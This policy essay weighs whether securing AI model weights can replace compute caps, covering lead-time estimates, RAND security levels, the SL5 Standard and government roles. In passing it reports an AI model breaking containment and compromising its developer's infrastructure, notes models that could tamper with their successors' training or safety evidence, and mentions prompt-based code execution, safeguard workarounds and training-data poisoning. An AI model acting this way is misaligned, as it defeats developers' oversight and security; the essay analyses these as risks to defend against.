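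The fifth premise combines two claims. The first is that the leader and its government will use the time well. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA, for example, or use the leader's newer models to find and fix software flaws before a follower's older model can exploit them. Such defences help less where attack is easier than defence. An excellent protein model might fail to find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model helped design.

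The second claim is that the leader's own model is not the main danger. But Anthropic's policy has a threshold for developers that rely heavily on AI systems with extensive access to their internal work. Such systems might interfere with how their successors are trained, or with the evidence the developer uses to judge whether they are safe. Securing the weights against theft would not prevent this, or stop the people in charge from misusing the model. Anthropic recommends that developers restrict even their chief executives at the threshold for automated research. Anyone who thinks these dangers outweigh the danger of proliferation has a reason to want a cap even if the first four premises are true.

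### What the weak form can do without

The strong form of the argument needs all five premises. The weak form, in which a developer secures its weights because no cap exists, needs much less. Theft still has to be faster than the other routes, or preventing it would achieve little, but the developer does not have to stop every thief. Clymer argues that partial security is worth having even if the most capable states can still break in, because it would be worse if terrorists and activist hackers could too, or if states could do it sooner.

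The weak form does not need the third and fourth premises. It holds even if other developers are numerous and well informed, so long as they would need noticeably longer to train an equal model than to steal one. It also does not need the claim that the leader's own model is not the main danger, since a developer that rejects this claim can support a cap and still guard its weights. It does need some benefit from delay, which means the leader must put the extra time to use or at least be less likely than the thief to cause harm.

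### Lead time depends on the fastest open route

A follower can end the lead by any route, so lead time equals the shortest of four times:

lead time = min(theft, distillation, publication, independent training)

Someone who steals a developer's methods still has to train a model, so the theft shortens the time for independent training and does not need a term of its own.

Suppose a follower could steal a model in 2 months, distil it in 8, train its own in 15, or wait 20 for someone to publish an equal one. The lead time is the shortest of these, 2 months. If the leader makes theft impossible, the lead time rises to 8 months, because distillation is then the fastest route. If the leader also keeps the model away from outside users, nobody can distil it, and the lead time rises to 15 months. Better security cannot extend it further, because the follower can train its own model without access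 to the leader's.

Securing weights delays only theft, so its value is limited by how quickly rivals could get a comparable model another way. Brundage's own goal is for stealing a model to cost much more than recreating it, which would give rivals a good reason to train their own.

### How long independent training takes

The cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance falls over time as chips get cheaper and methods get more efficient. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, which cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. More actors can therefore afford the same performance, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect. The same budget also buys a better model, which they call the performance effect, so the biggest spenders usually stay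 ahead even as their older capabilities spread.

The access effect can be turned into a rough estimate of how long a follower needs. Let R be the compute needed for the capability today, divided by the compute the follower can spend on a training run today. Let g be the yearly gain in efficiency from methods that reach the follower, and h the yearly growth of the follower's compute. After t years, the compute needed has fallen by a factor of g^t, while the follower's compute has grown by a factor of h^t. The follower can afford the run when these two factors, multiplied together, equal R. Solving for the time gives

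T = ln R ÷ (ln g + ln h)

where T is in years and ln is the natural logarithm.

For a follower with a tenth of the necessary compute (R = 10), whose methods become three times as efficient each year (g = 3) and whose compute doubles each year (h = 2), T = 2.30 ÷ (1.10 + 0.69) = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. These inputs are illustrative round numbers, not measurements. Changing them one at a time shows how much T depends on each.

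| Case | R | g | h | Time to train an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 3 | 2 | 15 months |
| No better methods reach the follower | 10 | 1 | 2 | 40 months |
| The follower's compute is frozen | 10 | 3 | 1 | 25 months |
| The follower steals methods worth a factor of 3 | 3.3 | 3 | 2 | 8 months |

In this example, stopping the spread of methods adds 25 months to the wait and freezing the follower's compute adds 10. Methods matter more because g is larger than h. In the last row, the follower steals methods once, and afterwards both its methods and its compute improve at the old rates. The theft cuts the wait almost in half, even though the weights never leave the leader's data centre.

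A larger theft could remove the wait. If a follower with R = 10 stole methods worth a factor of 10, it could start training an equal model at once. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay from the series Situational Awareness, that the algorithmic breakthroughs then under way would matter more within a few years than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He concluded that developers needed top-level security for their methods years before they needed it for their weights.

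Even a large head start in compute gives only a modest lead in time, because T grows with the logarithm of R. With g = 3 and h = 2, the follower closes a sixfold gap every year. The 12-month lead at the bottom of Anthropic's range would require R = 6, and the 24-month lead at the top R = 36.

Whether such leads are long enough depends on what the leader has to do with them. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts strategies by how much time they allow for safety work. Plan A has about ten years and needs strong international cooperation. Plan B has one to three years, which the US government secures. Plan C has only a company's existing lead of two to nine months. The 15-month lead in the starting example would be enough for a short version of Plan B, but the 8-month lead after a theft of methods would leave only Plan C. A later plan is meant for a responsible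 company leading by 1 to 12 months. Even with this plan, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome, according to a summary of it, *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*.

Securing weights cannot give the leader a ten-year head start. At a sixfold gain each year, the follower would take ten years to catch up only if it started with about one sixty-millionth of the necessary compute. Even with its compute frozen, it would have to start with less than one fifty-thousandth. People who think making advanced AI safe will take a decade therefore cannot rely on the leader's head start, however well the leader guards its weights.

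### A fixed cap also loses its effect

Better methods weaken a compute cap in the same way. Suppose a capability takes ten times as much compute today as a cap allows. At g = 3, the compute needed falls to the cap after ln 10 ÷ ln 3 = 2.1 years, or 25 months. From then on, anyone with enough chips for a legal training run can obtain the capability. The follower with frozen compute also takes 25 months, because in both cases compute stays constant while methods improve. A cap at a hundredth of the compute needed today would block the capability for 50 months.

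At g = 3, a regulator would have to cut the cap to a third of its previous level every year to keep excluding the capability. The threefold margin below DeepSeek-V3 in Scher and colleagues' treaty would last one year. Pilz and colleagues expect the same problem with a long pause agreed among developers, because as training gets cheaper, more and more outsiders will be able to build what the participants have agreed not to build.

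This is a problem for anyone who wants to set a cap once and leave it, but it does not justify replacing compute caps with weight security. In the starting example, a follower whose compute keeps growing needs only 15 months. Holding its compute at today's level would add ten months, a delay that weight security cannot provide.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the date when a follower can afford a training run, not when it has a working model. The follower first needs suitable data, skilled engineers and compute for experiments, and the run itself then takes months. So 15 months is too short an estimate for an inexperienced follower.

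The estimated waiting time is much too long for some specialised models. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed only about 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Similar tools could help in developing biological weapons. Many actors can already afford a training run of that size, so R is below 1 and the waiting time is zero. Neither securing weights nor capping training compute at 10^24 FLOP would keep such a capability from spreading.

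The formula also treats g and h as separate, although developers need compute to discover better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this link in its model, so spending on compute also speeds up algorithmic progress. If the model is right, freezing a follower's compute would also slow its research, and a follower working alone would need more than 25 months. A worldwide cap might last longer than 25 months for the same reason, as long as it also reduced the compute available for experiments.

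If a follower copies the leader, its progress depends on the leader's pace. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers a case in which American security is bad and Chinese progress comes mostly from leaked models and algorithms. American companies could then slow down early and keep almost all of their lead, because China would have less to copy. Better security would give them a longer lead, but they would lose more of it by slowing down, since China would have to rely on its own research and keep advancing while the American companies waited.

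AI could also change g suddenly by doing the research itself. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how systems that fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months, using the same amount of compute. It names two obstacles, which are that limited compute restricts how many experiments can run at once and that each new generation of models takes time to train. If g rose to 10 despite these obstacles, the follower in the starting example would need 9 months instead of 15, and a fixed cap set at a tenth of the compute a capability now requires would stop excluding that capability after a year.

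That possibility makes theft more serious than the comparison of four routes suggests. Clymer points out that a thief who steals a model capable of AI research can keep making discoveries with it, rather than getting only the methods the leader has discovered so far. Stealing one model could raise the follower's g and shorten the leader's advantage in every later model, so preventing the theft may be worth more than the extra months of lead time on that model alone.

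## Whether model weights can be protected from states

A developer that keeps criminals out may still have its model stolen by a foreign intelligence service, which can spend years on one target and use spies as well as hackers. The argument's second premise, that developers can secure their weights in time, therefore depends mostly on how well they can defend against states. States are also the followers most likely to have enough chips to build on what they steal.

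### RAND's five levels

RAND's scale comes from its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report defines five kinds of attacker by the people, time and money each could put into a single operation, and matches a security level to each.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
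| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes the same attacker for SL5. It adds that this attacker has expertise years ahead of anything public and can use access built up over decades.

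The same state can appear in both of the last two rows, depending on how badly it wants the model. If it treats the theft as routine intelligence work, SL4 should prevent it. If its leaders decide they must have the model, the budget may be a hundred times larger. Even SL5 doesn't guarantee protection against that, because Thiergart and colleagues define it only as security that "could plausibly thwart" such an operation.

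Renting the chips for a training run the size of Grok 4's would also cost roughly a billion dollars. A developer that forced thieves to spend that much would come close to Brundage's goal of making theft more expensive than training. A state that cannot buy enough chips might still pay for the theft, since it could not use the money to get the model any other way.

RAND's researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Some are ordinary hacking, in which an intruder uses a software flaw to run code on the developer's machines or tricks an employee into giving up a password. Others undermine access controls, for example by planting a weakness in the system that decides who may open which file. An attacker can also tap a cable, break into a building, or tamper with a server before delivery. Some attacks are specific to AI, such as a prompt that gets the software around a model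 to run the attacker's code. An intelligence agency can also bribe or blackmail an employee, or get one of its own people hired.

Criminals mostly use the cheap methods on that list, but a state can afford all of them and combine them. For example, a recruit inside the company might report which network equipment the company uses, so that the state's other agents can tamper with the next shipment.

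In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible and wanted developers to start early on the parts that would take years. One was a tamper-resistant hardware module that would hold the weights and let out only the model's answers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research to rank what AI security most needs. Designing and building such a module was still on the list, ranked eighth in importance. Confidential computing, which protects data inside the chip while it is being processed, came fourth. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first, which suggests that these experts don't expect engineering alone to keep states out.

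### Protecting a cluster is harder than protecting a file

Protecting a stored file is a mostly solved problem, because the owner can encrypt it and lock away the key. A model in use is harder to protect, because a chip needs the weights in readable form to compute with them. During training, thousands of chips hold parts of the model and exchange updates for months. Researchers keep running new code on the same machines throughout, and any of that code could copy the weights.

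A cluster also contains other things worth stealing. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect the developer's research and software, the data that goes into its models, and the models' outputs, which a rival could use for distillation. They want to prevent tampering and disruption as well as copying. A state that can't steal a model may try to damage it instead, perhaps by slipping text into the training data that makes the model misbehave later.

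Weights do have one advantage over most secrets, which is their size. A spy can memorise a formula or photograph a blueprint, but nobody can memorise a terabyte. If a thief has to send the weights out over a network,

time to copy = size of the file ÷ rate at which data can leave

Copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes three and a half hours. If the cluster's hardware limits outgoing data to one megabit per second, copying them takes about 144 days, even for an intruder who has the whole connection and goes unnoticed. That limit still allows around 30,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes per token. In the earlier example, where a follower could steal a model in 2 months, the limit alone would raise the time for theft over the network to almost 5 months.

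The limit works best for a model that the developer uses only internally. A company that sends its customers a trillion tokens a day sends about 4 terabytes of text, more than twice the size of Kimi K3. A cluster that handles a hundredth of this traffic sends out 40 gigabytes a day. A thief who replaced all of that with weights could steal a model the size of Kimi K3 in 39 days, but customers would notice. Hiding the weights in 1% of the cluster's traffic would take more than ten years. Compressing the weights would shorten both times. A developer with many customers therefore has to inspect what leaves its clusters as well as limit how much.

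Limits on the network don't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so the developer also has to control the building and the people who enter it.

### What the SL5 Standard requires

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit organisation founded in March 2025 that works with security engineers from leading AI developers. The standard is a first draft and mainly covers measures that developers must plan years in advance.

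Everything connected to the protected network has to be inside an area called a Red Zone. Its construction rules come from those for rooms where American intelligence staff handle secret material. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous shell that muffles sound. Windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them. Computers give off faint radio signals that reveal what they are doing, so shielding keeps those signals in, and special power equipment prevents anyone from reading the same information off the electricity supply. Staff enter through pairs of interlocking doors that stop anyone from following them in. Wireless devices are banned.

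The protected network has no connection to the internet. Within it, separate Weight Enclaves contain the machines that work directly on the weights. Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run there, so researchers can't run improvised experiments on the model itself. Most experiments happen in confined environments elsewhere on the network, without access to the weights. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers must go on encrypted disks.

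Each enclave must fit in a single facility, but some training runs are spread over several sites that constantly exchange updates. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may make such runs infeasible, and suggest one speculative alternative in which sites swap disks once a day. If nobody finds a good solution, a run under SL5 could use only as many chips as one facility holds. SL5 would then limit training compute as a side effect, though the limit would rise as developers built larger facilities.

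Thiergart and colleagues also want each AI chip to protect the weights even if an intruder controls the computer it is plugged into. The chip would receive encrypted data, decrypt it internally, and encrypt whatever it sent out. Chips would also prove their identity to one another and resist physical tampering. Current products fall short, since memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and manufacturers do not claim to protect against physical attacks. New protections take years to design, so a developer has to persuade chipmakers to start work long before it needs the protections.

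The standard sets five levels of staff clearance. Vetting runs from basic background checks at the lowest level to interviews with the candidate and people who know them at the highest two. Only people at the top level may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two of them must always be present. Two people must also approve operations on the weights. The standard expresses doubt that a private company can vet its employees well enough against the assumed attacker, and suggests that it may need the government's help. The insider may also be a model that moves beyond its intended boundaries, as in the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, which Baeza Garcia covered in *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (2026).

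Two technical problems have no known solution. Nobody can reliably detect text or code that an expert adversary has written to corrupt a model, yet developers have to keep bringing in new data. It is also unclear whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand an attack by a state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link.

The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its main reason is the arrival of AI that can do nearly all AI research, which a state would gain the most from stealing. Anthropic says its own threshold for automated research has already been met, so models that can do much of the research may exist for a year or more before anyone can protect them from a determined state.

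### Where developers stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The newspaper also quoted Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

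Anthropic disputed how the newspaper described the reviews, and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Faisal adds that Reuters could not independently confirm the report. The lack of access is a fair objection to the exact rating, since reviewers may have missed good defences, though they may equally have missed weaknesses. But Anthropic does not say it could stop a state from stealing its weights.

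The ASL-3 protections described in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) are meant to stop criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies, according to the summary of the relevant appendix in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that attack with new chains of zero-days, which are software flaws still unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently meet a standard that covered those attackers.

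The exclusion of insiders may explain part of the low rating, since RAND counts them among the attackers SL3 should stop. Anthropic earlier left out the more sophisticated insiders because it did not consider its own staff a major source of risk. That reasoning is harder to defend for a model that can speed up AI research, because a state would have good reason to recruit an employee to steal it.

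Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, and several resemble parts of the SL5 Standard. They include limits on how fast data can leave, two-person approval for access to weights, and lists of permitted software. The company redacted its caveats on six of the ten. Redacting them is sensible because the caveats would help an attacker, but the public has to take the strength of these controls largely on trust.

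Anthropic recommends that the industry have security of about SL4 for models past Anthropic's automated-research threshold. If the reviews are roughly right, both companies are at least one level below that. By RAND's figures, the attacker at SL4 has ten times as many people and ten times as much money as the attacker at SL3, and also has a state's power to intercept communications and protect its agents from prosecution. For a developer close to fully automating AI research, Thiergart and colleagues want security one level above Anthropic's recommendation.

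*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes both companies recruiting former intelligence staff to try to improve their security. Anthropic has also postponed its next training run by at least six weeks, which gives it time to fix software and remove access that people don't need, but not to build shielded facilities or redesign a chip.

So the second premise is roughly true for criminals but currently false for the most capable states. The strong form of the substitution needs the premise to be true for both, so it currently fails. The weak form can still hold because it does not depend on stopping every thief.

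### The record of thefts

The International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts, found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. That still seems to be true a year later, since the press reports on the December 2026 reviews discuss theft as a danger but describe no case of it.

But weights have also leaked without hacking, through people the developer had trusted with a copy. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted it online. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models.

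Insiders have also taken other secrets. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied documents about the company's AI chips and data centres for about a year while planning to work in China.

In the closest reported case at Anthropic, contractors gained access to models but took no weights. They worked for companies that label data for Anthropic, and they exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's interface. The key let them reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they had access to this model for roughly two weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes. An intelligence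 service would be more careful than the contractors were, and a tip would be unlikely.

The absence of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Copying the weights leaves the original file in place, and a state that has a copy benefits from keeping quiet so that the developer doesn't fix the vulnerability. The behavior of Chinese developers is slightly better evidence against regular theft. If China had been regularly stealing the best American models, its developers would have had less need for the smuggled chips and distillation to which Anthropic attributes their progress. However, their behavior would not reveal a copy that an intelligence agency kept secret.

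States may also have had little reason so far to try hard to steal weights, since distillation is cheap and good open-weight models are free. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects this to change because it thinks each measure against distillation, and each stricter check on customers, makes stealing the weights comparatively more attractive. The record so far is therefore a poor guide to what states will do once the easier options close.

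### The cost to research

Strong security slows down the people who work under it. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that, according to Rosen, the companies would have to cut their systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. These measures could delay new models. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, has objected that competing firms will put off strong security to avoid such delays.

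Slower research may well be worth accepting for a country that wants to stay ahead. Suppose security slows a developer's research by 10%, so it loses 1.2 months of progress in a year. In the earlier example, theft cut the lead from 8 months to 2, a loss of 6. Security is then worthwhile if it prevents a theft that had more than a 20% chance of happening that year (1.2 ÷ 6).

The trade-off is different for a company. The likely thief is a foreign state, but the company competes for customers mostly with other American companies, which are not going to steal its weights. It loses the 1.2 months against these competitors and gains nothing over them in return. A company may therefore postpone security even if it agrees that security is good for the country. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do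 a lot more". If every developer had to meet the same standard, none would fall behind its domestic competitors by meeting it.

Brundage's point that few researchers handle the weights directly suggests that the burden need not be so heavy, since a developer can restrict access to the weights without changing most daily work. Thiergart and colleagues use the same idea when they put experiments outside the enclaves. Still, they cut the whole research network off from the internet, and researchers who study a model's internal workings do need the weights. Much of that work is safety research, so the heaviest burden would fall partly on safety researchers, whom the lead time is meant to help.

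Automation may reduce the burden of security. Thiergart and colleagues expect developers near full automation to earn more from using their models internally than from selling access to them. A developer with few outside customers has less traffic to inspect, and an AI system running experiments inside a closed network isn't slowed by the interlocking doors. But a month's delay would also set back progress the most at this stage, so developers would be most tempted to postpone security measures when the danger of theft was greatest.

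### AI that finds software flaws

AI systems have become very good at finding the flaws that let intruders in. Well-known security specialists said in March 2026 that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them (Otto, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, 2026). The next month Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model to give defenders time to prepare. Some researchers doubted how much Mythos added to the danger, but only because they thought smaller, openly available models could already do much of the same (Fortune, 2026).

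Attackers and defenders use the same skills to find security holes. In September, someone in a bug-hunting programme used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI's ChatGPT, as Rao (2026) reported in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. In such a programme the finder reports the hole so that the company can close it, whereas a spy with the same model would have kept it secret so that it stayed open.

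An AI developer has some advantages over a state trying to steal its weights. It has the best models before anyone else and can search its own code for vulnerabilities, while outsiders normally can't see that code. It can also reduce the amount of code that needs checking by using a Weight Enclave, which runs only a small amount of approved software. A model could check this software much more thoroughly than the millions of lines on an ordinary office network. Small programs of this kind would also be the most practical candidates for formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system has certain security properties. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked formal verification ninth among their priorities.

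Attackers have an advantage because one overlooked flaw may be enough. A developer also depends on other companies' software and equipment, and must wait for someone else to fix any flaws it finds there. Anthropic is adding computing sites from several providers, some with better security than others, and expects attackers' abilities to grow faster than its defences mature. If that is right, a developer that stays at SL3 will become easier to steal from each year.

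Defenders could do better over a longer period, because a program has a finite number of flaws and each repair lasts until someone changes the code. States would then have to rely on the methods that better software does least to stop, such as bribing an employee or tampering with a chip on its way to the data centre.

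## What governments would have to contribute

Police and intelligence agencies are better placed than a software company to catch a spy who bribes an employee or tampers with a shipment of chips. This is one reason the second premise, that developers can secure their weights in time, assumes government help. That help would have to cover threat intelligence, staff vetting, tests of developers' defenses by government hackers, secure sites and hardware, funding, legal duties, and deterrence of thieves. By December 2026 the US government had begun to offer intelligence and advice but still largely left developers to decide how much security to buy.

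### Why a company cannot do it alone

A company may detect attacks on its own network, but an intelligence agency can intercept the attacker's messages and learn of an operation before it starts. Agencies are wary of passing on such warnings because the attacker could learn of the interception from a leak. They do share some information. In December the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, said that foreign services were "actively targeting" AI companies and that it was working with the companies against them (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). In July, however, former officials had told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies were not keeping pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

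Vetting staff is also easier for a state. A private employer can check references and criminal records but can't search intelligence files for a candidate's foreign contacts. The US government does this for people who handle its secrets, but researchers working on commercial AI models usually don't. Extending the existing security clearance system to AI companies would exclude many of their researchers, because the government normally clears only citizens. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue for vetting based on risk, which they think would let American companies keep hiring the best people from abroad.

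Vetting files are themselves worth stealing. In his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish recalled how Chinese state hackers took 22 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management. The forms behind such records list debts, romantic relationships and foreign contacts, which a blackmailer could use. The CIA kept its files elsewhere, but China could still identify CIA officers posing as diplomats because they were missing from the stolen records.

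Developers have been hiring people who used to do this work for the government. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 by mid-November 2026, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). Some of its recruits from the intelligence agencies monitor Anthropic's own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA. Constantin adds that an FBI veteran runs OpenAI's corporate security and that Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on its board. These people know how foreign services recruit, but they generally lose their official powers and access to current intelligence when they leave government.

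A developer can't be sure its defences would stop a state until an attacker with similar abilities has tested them. It can hire private testers, and OpenAI announced in November that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in its systems. But private testers lack the decades of hidden access that Thiergart and colleagues attribute to the most capable states, and they can't legally break into a chip supplier or phone network that hasn't agreed to the test. In June Anthropic said it would eventually like to see, among other things, test attacks by government agencies, so such tests were probably not yet routine.

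Governments can put armed guards around a site and close the airspace above it. An executive order of January 2025 made federal sites available for AI data centres. The think tank CNAS (2025) told the incoming administration that it also needed to improve security for data centres and high-risk models. Securing hardware is harder, because chipmakers have little reason to redesign chips for protections that most customers won't pay for. A government could fund the redesign, or refuse to buy chips without those protections.

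Ladish guessed that security against the most capable states would take about a third of an AI company's budget. Anthropic is spending nearly $40 billion a year on computing alone, a third of which is about $13 billion. The guess is probably too high for a company this large, since the cost of vetting staff or designing a secure chip doesn't rise in proportion to the number of chips. Even spending a tenth of its budget on security would put a company at a disadvantage against competitors that spent nothing, unless public money covered the cost or a law made every developer spend.

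No company can impose such a law on its competitors. The European Union has the beginnings of one in Article 55 of its AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. However, "adequate" could be read as anything from SL2 to SL5.

Only a state can credibly threaten another state with sanctions or retaliation. Such threats work if the thief expects to be caught, and Ladish doubts that a state stealing weights would be. He compared leaked lists of NSA targets with publicly known break-ins, found that most of the targets had never come to light, and concluded that victims rarely detect attacks by states. Deterrence therefore depends partly on how well developers monitor their systems.

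### Requests to Washington

In February 2025 the White House's science office asked for ideas for a national AI plan. METR's first request, in *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan*, was for the government to work with companies to improve the security that leading developers could achieve. METR also wanted officials to be ready, if circumstances called for it, to require stronger security above some level of capability and reports on training runs above some scale. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, proposed giving AI companies privileged access to the power grid only if they could show that their security measures would prevent foreign theft.

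By October 2026 a leading developer, OpenAI, was also calling on governments to require developers, the firms that host or deploy their models, and users to secure the systems they control. Most of its proposal, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, concerns using AI to defend the rest of society against hackers. But the call for stricter rules also drew on OpenAI's own failure, as the company disclosed that its models had compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure in the incident involving Hugging Face.

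A month later, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the federal government must treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility, not "a private business decision". That goes further than METR's request for collaboration. The case for it is strong, because good advice doesn't change a company's commercial reasons to underspend on security.

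### What the government has done

President Trump issued two directives in June 2026. The executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary framework for developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access, and told agencies to create a clearinghouse for information on AI and cybersecurity, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the order's stated aims include protecting American intellectual property from theft.

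The second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), deals more directly with theft. In it, Trump told the defence secretary, the NSA's director and other senior officials to work with companies on security protocols that would prevent anyone from stealing, copying or compromising advanced models. He also told agencies to help industry secure the data centres. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes a parallel instruction to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies, though its purpose is to get their models to national security staff faster. Six months later, reviewers reportedly still placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, so any protocols the companies had agreed with the government had not yet made them safe from states.

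The government was less deferential when it worried about a particular model. Also in June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) calls this the first use of American export controls directly on model weights. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two of the country's most capable models, presumably the same two, went offline worldwide for 18 days that month because of government action.

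### Objections to the state's involvement

These events support the objection that government help brings government control. A developer that relies on the NSA for warnings and on federal land for its clusters would find it hard to refuse the government's other requests. That control may also be secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the administration's framework for AI models as an unpublished, de facto licensing system. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

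The rules a developer must follow can be public even though the details of its defences have to stay secret. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would have government agencies publish a scale of hazards with the safeguards each level requires, and put independent examiners inside AI companies. The Pentagon already stations inspectors in its contractors' factories. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute says in Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026) that some AI companies might not want the oversight that traditional defence firms have. If they accept government help but avoid that oversight, they will operate with the secrecy of a defence programme and few of its checks.

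Government help may also entrench a few national firms. No agency could vet the staff and guard the sites of a hundred companies, so officials would choose a handful, probably those already leading. Supporters can reply that only the few developers whose models would be dangerous if stolen need this protection, and that the government can demand something in return, as the Future of Life Institute suggested it do for access to the grid. This reply addresses unfair competition better than concentration of power, because security prevents proliferation by keeping the most capable models in few hands, and those few gain more power as it succeeds.

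Help from a state also does not protect the weights against that state. The officials who vet the staff and inspect the defences know how to get past them, and a government can order a company to hand over its model. Trump's June memo also bars suppliers from disabling systems that the military depends on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. A developer that found a dangerous flaw in its model might therefore be unable to withdraw the model from the armed forces. The memo forbids using AI for unlawful surveillance of Americans, but the privacy group EPIC calls its assurances on civil liberties "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

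Developers could split control of the weights so that no official or executive could move them alone, for example by requiring two approvals, one of them from an independent body. This would stop a rogue official but not a government that had the law and the courts on its side. People who fear such a government need limits on what the state may do with AI, or on what anyone may build.

The last objection is that the government wants an advantage, not non-proliferation. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memo, the White House promises the best AI in the world for "America's defenders" and orders agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more custodial attitude in the two June directives, but Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) thinks they keep the administration's preference for innovation and light regulation.

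A government that cares only about advantage would still want to keep rivals from stealing American models, so this objection does little to weaken the second premise. It weakens the fifth more, which requires the leader to use its lead time well, because a government in a hurry to exploit its lead won't want developers to use that time for safety work. The government may also want to run models on its own machines, and each additional cluster that holds the weights is another place to steal them from.

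### Securing a cluster and policing it

A government able to secure every frontier cluster in its territory would have most of what it needs to enforce a compute cap there. Under the SL5 Standard, only approved code runs on the machines that hold the weights, and guards control who enters. Inspectors given access to these clusters could see how many chips a developer had, how long they ran and which jobs they ran.

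| What the government must do | To secure weights against states | To enforce a cap at home |
|---|---|---|
| Find the clusters | Those that hold frontier models | All those able to exceed the cap |
| Know which code is running | Yes, so that none of it copies the weights | Yes, to tell one large run from many small ones |
| Count chips and running time | No | Yes |
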